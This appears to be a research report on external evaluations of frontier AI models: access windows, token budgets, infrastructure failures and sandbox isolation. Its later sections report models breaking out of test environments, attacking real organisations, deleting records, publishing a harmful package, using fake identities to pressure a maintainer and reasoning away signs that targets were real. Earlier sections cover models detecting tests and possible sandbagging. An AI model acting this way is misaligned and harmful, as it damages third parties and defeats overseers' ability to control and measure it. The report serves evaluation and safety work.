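In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that it was becoming harder to tell a "genuinely aligned" model from one "merely responding to the test".

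Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. It helped write the statement in Anthropic's system card that this testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic called the work inconclusive and said it was still interested in outside testing with Apollo.

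AISI published findings after three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances of it doing so. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed the model two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could have missed very rare sabotage.

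Mowshowitz argued that three working days allow only limited automated tests. AISI's experience broadly supports this, since it could answer a narrow question with its own set of tasks. Apollo needed new experiments. Its decision not to make a formal assessment seems right, because one might have made a clean preliminary result look like stronger evidence than it was. More time would have let Apollo try to solve the problem, though it might not have succeeded.

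Both evaluators were studying the model's behaviour, but sandbagging could cause the same difficulty in a capability evaluation.

### The standard of 20 business days

Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators appropriate access to a model, information about it, and enough time and resources to test it. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code defines appropriate access only in general terms, such as "best practice" and "the state of the art".

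The Code is more specific about time. Chen quotes its appendix, which calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers that the most capable models could pose.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies' duties under the EU's AI Act are legally binding. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet those duties, while other companies have to show this in another way. Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as a requirement for signatories, but the word "most" allows exceptions.

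AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators should have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. The standard binds only those who agree to follow it.

None of the documented access windows clearly reached the standard of 20 business days. METR's access to GPT-5 came closest. Chen reports that METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but it is unclear whether METR kept access throughout. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the standard.

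A short window doesn't necessarily breach the Code, because a developer could argue that a small update to a familiar model needs less testing. That argument is weaker for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out the next level of dangerous capability.

### The cost of more time

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. These evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. With longer access, evaluators could build tests for a particular model and repeat them often enough to get reliable figures. But the developer would have to supervise the evaluators for longer and might have to delay the release.

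Delay is a serious drawback when releases are frequent. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, so waiting for the final version before starting a full evaluation would have used more than a third of the time between those releases. Starting with an earlier checkpoint would reduce the delay, but the model might change before release.

But release dates don't explain every short window. SecureBio lost access to its GPT-5.5 checkpoints on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published the model's system card. SecureBio's question sets had given clear results. The model was among the best SecureBio had tested and outscored every human expert. The longer agent tasks were less conclusive, and extra days might have helped, though OpenAI also needed time to consider the findings.

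A short evaluation can be enough when the model succeeds. CAISI's one-week cyber evaluation of Opus 4.6 used tens of millions of tokens and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. More time helps most when a model seems to fail.

Automation can save time, since an evaluator can run many tasks at once and use another model to screen the transcripts, but a monitor set up to detect one problem can easily miss another. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR used an AI monitor to check 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But people who read some of the transcripts noticed that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test.

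Developers also automate their own testing under time pressure. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating that same model and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests this way, and that hurried staff might accept code they didn't fully understand, but it judged the risk to be low for Opus 4.6. Even with this help, Anthropic skipped 3 of the 40 tasks in a public cyber benchmark because of infrastructure and time constraints.

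The burden of requiring 20 days for every minor update would probably outweigh the benefit. A developer could instead offer a shorter window and agree in advance to extend it if the evaluator found an ambiguous result or the model came close to a danger threshold. Apollo could have used such an extension for Opus 4.6.

### Periodic assessments

For some risks, even a long test before release comes too late. After evaluating GPT-5, METR noted that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed. A developer may use a model internally before releasing it, and someone could steal the weights during that period. In its projections for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similarly capable models internally 60 days earlier. METR recommends assessing these risks before or during training, or leaving a margin for further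 progress.

METR has also begun to assess developers over set periods, separately from its evaluations of individual models. METR ran one such exercise from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. It now recommends that developers work with it to produce and share evidence on three questions about their internal use of AI:

- What do past incidents reveal about the models' alignment, and could training have hidden signs of something worse?
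- Could AI agents working inside the company cause serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI speeding up the company's progress in building more capable models?

An evaluator can't answer these questions by testing one model for two weeks, because the answers depend on how the company trains, uses and monitors all its models. Without a release deadline, the evaluator also has more freedom to develop new experiments and plan its staffing.

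An assessment can also follow soon after a release. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk is dated 11 February 2026, six days after the model came out. Anthropic shared an unredacted copy with METR, whose *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. The review came too late to affect the original release but could still influence how Anthropic used the model afterwards.

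The main weakness of periodic assessment is that new models can appear between exercises. METR's first exercise ended in March 2026 and its second began in August. In between, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 in April and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5 in July. Releasing a model greatly increases the number of people who could misuse it, so evaluators need to test its safeguards beforehand.

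Periodic assessment therefore suits risks inside the company better than misuse by the public. If a periodic assessment left a margin for further progress, a developer could also run a shorter check before each release to confirm that the new model stayed within it. A model that exceeded the margin would need a fuller assessment first.

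## Compute budgets and unreliable infrastructure

Even with the final checkpoint and several weeks of access, an evaluator has to decide when to stop each attempt. Harnesses usually cap the tokens, time or steps a model may use. If the model reaches the cap before it finishes, it gets the same score as a model that could never have finished.

### How a cap lowers a score

An agent can use up a large token budget in few steps because it rereads the record of its work at every step. If that record averages 50,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million tokens lasts 50 steps. Many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary, so that the model can keep working after the record grows too long to read at once.

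When an evaluation has a time limit, a slow harness can lower a model's score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that on Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in another harness, Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when the model had up to 32 times as long, because Terminus-2 had mainly made it slower.

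At the standard time limit, more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout, with the share ranging from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. Such a limit matters little to an attacker who can leave a model running overnight. At the longest limit, few attempts timed out except those by small models, so the remaining failures were better evidence that the models could not do the tasks.

### Tests with larger budgets

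For a long time, larger budgets made little difference in cyber tests because models tended to get stuck early. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes how AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. They gave models much larger budgets on some of their private cyber tasks, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 steps. All the models did better with larger budgets, but those released in November 2025 gained more than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

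Each doubling of the token budget raised models' success rates in AISI's evaluations by roughly the same amount. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, each doubling adds about five percentage points, so the next five would take 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that the pattern might not hold outside cyber tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. In half the attempts, the harness told the model whether each answer was correct. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and any correct answer counted. The table shows how much the average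 score rose between the largest budget evaluators typically use and the budget in this study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
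| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is consistent with the small gains on software tasks because the starting budgets differ. Some published evaluations of these benchmarks already allow many millions of tokens, and most of the gain comes before that point.

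Medicine is an exception, since every model stopped improving on HealthBench within the typical budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, large budgets matter more for cyber evaluations than for biology question sets. However, none of these benchmarks directly tests dangerous biological knowledge.

### Why caps hide the longest tasks

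AISI also compared the time a skilled person needs for a task to the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Models need thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for hour-long tasks, and billions for week-long tasks. Token counts varied a lot around this trend, but the trend means that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

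The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's main definition. For the best recent models, AISI's estimate on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours when it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, which would shorten the horizon's doubling time by more than a third.

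AISI knows that its 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that it kept the limit so that it could compare models over time. It also kept the limit because, without it, the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

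A low cap can therefore be a sensible way to compare models but a poor way to judge whether one of them is dangerous. Even in comparisons, it hides some of the advantage of newer models, which make better use of large budgets.

### The Last Ones at 100 million tokens

An attack on AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

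In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs at the full budget. Three older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so comparisons with them are weakest at the largest budgets.

Mythos Preview was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger token budget. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

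McFadyen and colleagues found that two models levelled off on The Last Ones before reaching 100 million tokens. The newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off after completing most of the steps on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at a much lower point. Sonnet 4.5's failure is more informative than a failure at a small budget, because extra tokens had stopped helping. A different harness might still have produced a better result.

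### Repeated attempts and zero successes

A model that fails a task once may succeed on another attempt. If it has probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A score of 5% therefore greatly understates the chance of success for an attacker who can try 50 times and needs to succeed only once.

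The same formula shows how high a model's success rate could still be after it fails all *n* attempts. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that succeeds one time in four could still fail ten attempts in a row on a cyber range. Partial progress can help an evaluator judge how likely that success rate is, since a model that never gets past the first few steps probably isn't close to finishing.

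Small samples could also account for the conflicting results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. OpenAI published both 1 and 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI reported 3. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts 38% of the time, and at least three times 32% of the time.

Averages over many tasks are steadier but still vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software benchmark. Scores based on one attempt per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the attempt used.

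The formula doesn't work on an average score when tasks differ in difficulty. If AISI's expert cyber tasks had all been equally hard for GPT-5.5, its single-attempt success rate of 66.7% would imply that it solved 99.6% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 90.5%, so some tasks were much harder for it than the average suggests. The formula also requires attempts to be independent. If the harness lacks a necessary tool, 100 failures provide no more evidence about the model than one.

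With a fixed number of tokens, an evaluator must choose between more attempts and longer ones. A single attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens might succeed, whereas ten attempts with 10 million each would almost certainly all fail. On Humanity's Last Exam, more attempts work better. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget for one long attempt into ten short ones, the share of questions that models answered correctly at least once rose from 42% to 61%.

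### Crashes that count as failures

An attempt can also end because of a problem outside the model. The company that runs the model may reject a request because the evaluator has sent too many that minute, or the test machine may run out of memory. If the harness records only that the task is unfinished, the grader marks it as a failure. A crash in the middle of a task usually lowers scores, though other setup errors can raise them.

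Small error rates add up over a long run. If each of 200 calls to the model has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, 18% of runs will crash. With 1,000 calls, the number of steps Irregular allowed, 63% will crash. If crashes happen at random, a model that would otherwise succeed 30% of the time will appear to succeed 25% of the time in the shorter runs and 11% in the longer ones. Raising the token budget without making the infrastructure more reliable can therefore replace false negatives caused by running out of tokens with false negatives caused by crashes.

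The best-documented cases come from ordinary agent tests. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models managed companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to one model failed, as did 8 calls to another. The software treated each failed call as a decision to order nothing and recorded it as a rule violation. One model had exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and its failures stopped once the researchers slowed the requests. In seven calls in the next round, the other model used its entire output allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer.

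When a model reasons until its allowance runs out, the failure is harder to classify than a rejected request. A rejected request provides no information about the model, but a model that exhausts its allowance might fail the same way in real use.

Infrastructure failures can look even more like the model's own behaviour. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot agent that lost its connection to the service processing its camera images. The agent correctly reported that its vision was down, but the grader marked the task as failed. The researchers also found that they had counted 30 episodes with connection errors as failures. They now rerun such episodes.

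The people who contributed tasks to Terminal-Bench set memory and disk limits based on their own use, and sometimes set them too low. Buchanan and colleagues found problems with the computing environment in about 8 of the 89 tasks. In some tasks, even the known correct solution reached the memory or disk limit. The team raised the limits to at least 50% above what that solution needed.

They also cite two measurements of how much such details matter. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) showed that changing only the infrastructure's configuration can shift a model's score. The Chinese developer Z.ai repaired the environments in the same benchmark and found that Claude Opus 4.5's score changed by 5.5 points. A shift of that size could move a model across a danger threshold.

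Evaluators don't agree on how to count crashes. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reviewed the code of evaluation projects and found one that counted crashed environments as failures but left out tasks where the model produced no code. The published results did not distinguish the two. Another project counted errors as wrong answers.

Leaving crashed runs out of the score is better than counting them as failures, but it can still distort the result. Longer runs have more chances to crash, so the remaining runs will contain too many short tasks. The best remedy is to repeat the crashed runs, though an evaluator with two days left may not have time. A rerun also needs a fresh environment if the model changed something before the crash.

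At a minimum, an evaluator can report how many planned runs produced a score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use tools, reports that 2,062 of the 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments (99.5%) did. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a software benchmark for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model had solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could have been between 67% and 71%. Readers can calculate this range only if they know how many problems are missing.

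### Who pays for the tokens

A single long run can be cheap. In tests AISI published in March 2026, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 71 cyber tasks five times each would cost about $3,600. Ruling out a success rate above 1% on every task would take about 300 runs per task and cost more than $210,000. Newer or larger models may cost more per token.

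METR pays for little of the compute it uses. It is funded mainly by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided access and tokens. METR uses so many tokens that when someone stole one of its API keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits, it did not notice for weeks (METR, 2026).

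Free tokens from a developer let a nonprofit run tests it might not otherwise afford, but they also give the developer influence over the size of the test. A developer that grants a small allowance, or limits the number of requests per minute, will tend to make its model look less capable. This can be unintentional, since computing capacity may be scarce just before a release.

Even an evaluator that can pay for its own tokens depends on the developer for the capacity to run an unreleased model. Independent funding would do more to reduce the risk that a company would punish a critical report by withdrawing tokens that METR also uses for research. METR says it discloses any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

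Before testing, a developer and an evaluator could agree on a minimum number of tokens and a minimum request rate. The evaluation report could then state both, and whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out, so that readers could see whether the budget had limited the result.

The evaluator also has costs that free tokens don't cover. AISI lists a place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to model providers, and computers to host models. Reliable versions of these would prevent many of the crashes described above.

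### Whether large budgets exaggerate the threat

Some criminals could not afford the budgets that evaluators use, so a test with a very large budget might overstate the threat they pose. Irregular therefore proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when budgets are very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

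Judged by cost per success, a budget of 50 million tokens is modest. At $10 per attempt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success on average, and one that succeeds 1% of the time costs $1,000. Many criminals could afford that. Cost is a stronger objection to budgets of billions of tokens, or to models that are far more expensive to run.

The objection is also stronger for attempts than for tokens. A real company might notice the first failed attack and block the second, which AISI's undefended ranges would not do. Telling a model whether its answer is correct can also be unrealistic. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers raised scores by 25 points when they received this feedback and by 9 points when they did not. An attacker can often see whether an exploit worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn of a mistake for days.

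Extra inference compute cannot make every weak model dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the gains diminish and eventually level off. Models trained with more compute score higher at every inference budget.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, which shows what both a person with little money and a well-funded group could do. This seems better than choosing one realistic budget, because attackers differ and tokens are getting cheaper. A token budget that only a government can afford when a model comes out may be affordable for a criminal gang a few years later.

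### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Testing at several budgets multiplies the number of runs, so evaluators need to save compute elsewhere. Most run every task the same number of times, even when the result is clear after a few attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, introduces optstop, a free tool that ends testing early where the estimate is good enough.

As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval for each task and each group of tasks. This is a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. An evaluator might set optstop to end testing when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It also ends testing if the interval is barely narrowing. Otherwise, testing continues to the planned end.

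Early stopping is risky when a model rarely succeeds, because a long series of failures looks like a precise estimate of zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop by default treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so testing continues longer.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials. The tool would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

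These savings are large, but the tests used questions and writing tasks, not long agent tasks. An evaluation with only five or ten runs per task has far fewer runs to cut. The protection for rare successes played no part in the main experiment, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately. In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so results close to a danger threshold call for caution.

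The tool also can't detect whether each attempt had enough tokens. If every attempt at The Last Ones stopped at 10 million tokens, optstop could produce a very precise estimate of zero. AISI is working separately on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets a model reach harder tasks. Evaluators could use the two methods together. If optstop cut 57% of the runs in an evaluation and the runs used about the same number of tokens, the evaluator could give each remaining run more than twice as many tokens without increasing the total.

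## Isolating the test environment

An agent explores more of its surroundings the longer it works on a hard task, so in a long run it may find a gap in the sandbox that it would miss in a short one. During cyber tests in 2026, Claude models found internet connections that their evaluators didn't know were open and used them to break into real organisations' systems. Each of those runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

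Evaluators isolate a test to protect people outside it and to know, when they interpret the score, what the model could and couldn't reach.

### What isolation consists of

A sandbox has two boundaries, one between the agent and the evaluator's systems and another between the agent and the internet. An evaluator can close one and leave the other open, as AISI did in the test that led to its July 2026 incident. Its agents worked on virtual machines, or simulated computers, that were cut off from the rest of AISI's infrastructure, but they could use the internet freely.

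The model usually runs on the developer's servers. The harness passes the model's commands to the sandbox and sends back the results, so a closed test needs only one outside connection, to the developer's API. The evaluator can block all other connections or allow a short list of other addresses.

Evaluators also need to isolate credentials, because an agent may find any password or key left in its environment. The harness uses an API key, a code that identifies the customer to the developer's servers, and the theft of METR's key showed how much a stranger can spend with one. The evaluator can keep the harness's key outside the sandbox and run the test with accounts that give access to nothing else.

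Before a run, someone has to verify that the test environment is isolated. A settings file shows what the engineers intended, which may not be what they built. A direct check is to try to reach an outside address from every machine the agent might control. A cyber range can contain many machines, and a single one with an open connection to the outside is enough to defeat the isolation.

A monitor can read the model's reasoning, its commands and the network traffic during the run. The monitor may be a set of fixed rules or another language model. It can't detect a violation unless the evaluator tells it which targets and actions the test permits.

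The monitor also needs a way to stop the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A transcript review could detect the same command, but only after the model had carried it out.

A sandbox can also leak information to the agent inside it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which staff put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that can do this has good reason to think it is being tested.

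### Why cyber tests run without the usual safeguards

Classifiers that block help with cyberattacks would hide some of what a model can do, so evaluators switch them off for cyber tests. The developer uses the results to decide how strong the released model's safeguards need to be.

The Claude models in Anthropic's first three reported incidents still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions. But they lacked the classifiers and monitoring that come with a released model. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents.

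Cyber tests therefore remove a layer of protection in a setting that already encourages risky behaviour. Anthropic points out that these tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even rare kinds of misconduct will probably occur.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own cyber tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model broke into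 the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic later found a seventh run, which was a fourth incident.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration that followed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed. The prompts also didn't limit where a model could look for the flag.

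| Model | Runs | Harm to real organisations | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Break-ins at third parties | Tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke in |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a company's credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Saw signs of the real internet but reasoned that it was in a simulation |
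| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its impact. The database the model reached held several hundred rows of production data. The package that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour before the public registry's security systems removed it. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

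Several ordinary precautions might have prevented these incidents. A connection test before the first run would have revealed the open route. A web search would have shown that the fictional target in the Opus 4.7 case had the same name as a real website. The Opus 4.6 case suggests also giving the agent a reliable way to end its own task. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

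Anthropic was also unlikely to catch the problem afterwards. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact. It doesn't give the sample size. If it had reviewed a random 10% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 53% chance of missing all six that led to break-ins.

The larger review was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. The missed set contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

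Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This makes it unlikely that many similar cases remain, but four known incidents are too few to measure how well the search works. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

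### AISI's deliberate internet access

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and because human attackers have it too. In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an agent took actions outside the scope of the test against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

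In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

AISI had neither told the agents to leave real people alone nor limited what they could do on the internet. Such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for those models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

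On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers.

The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. The alert also depended on unusual traffic, so an agent that misbehaved over ordinary connections might have continued longer.

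According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This figure, from AISI's tests, is not comparable with Anthropic's own figure of six in 141,006 runs. AISI's figure covers one model on a hard task with a connection that AISI had told it about or left for it to use, while Anthropic's covers many tests in which the model probably never had a connection.

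The open internet also let one run affect another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. If a later agent had succeeded with an earlier agent's help, its success would have shown little about what it could do alone. For the same reason, the nine Mythos 5 runs may not be independent cases of misconduct.

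### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI had another incident besides the Hugging Face escape. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes a test at Irregular in which a misconfiguration gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet, where they exploited a real site. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests.

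In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers less severe cases. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

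These incidents need different remedies. A connection test could have caught the misconfigurations at Irregular, but it would not have revealed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used to escape, and AISI already knew its connection was open.

### How a false statement spoils the measurement

Suppose an evaluator tells a model that it has no internet access, and the model then attacks a real company. The model may have believed this and taken the company for part of the exercise, or it may have realised that the company was real and attacked anyway. The commands in the transcript would be the same either way, but the first explanation points to a badly run test and the second to a model with poor judgement.

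The chain of thought doesn't settle the question, because a model may reason its way to whichever conclusion lets it continue. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but the results made it more critical of the models, most of all Mythos 5.

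Anthropic also showed the same outputs to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough and that the model had interpreted it in a biased way. But the missing context included the prompt, so the comparison can't rule out that the prompt's false statement caused some of the bias.

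The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but treated the attack as permitted by the test. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of scope might well have prevented that incident. The internal research model kept attacking in most of the replays, although it had stopped on its own in the original incident.

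The false statement can also distort capability scores. A model that thinks it has no connection may not try to download a tool it needs, while one that discovers the connection may get help the evaluator didn't intend. If the model discovers the connection in one run but not in another, the two runs measure different things.

AISI's October follow-up tested how Mythos 5 responded to better information. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the harness's summary of the model's earlier work to include facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer. A simulator with no internet access produced the results of the model's actions.

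After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. An evaluator who had only interviewed the model would have expected it to behave much better than it did.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers were concerned that the instruction didn't always work. Still, it had a far larger effect than the 16 facts, which is a good reason to state prohibitions outright. An instruction in the original prompt might work even better.

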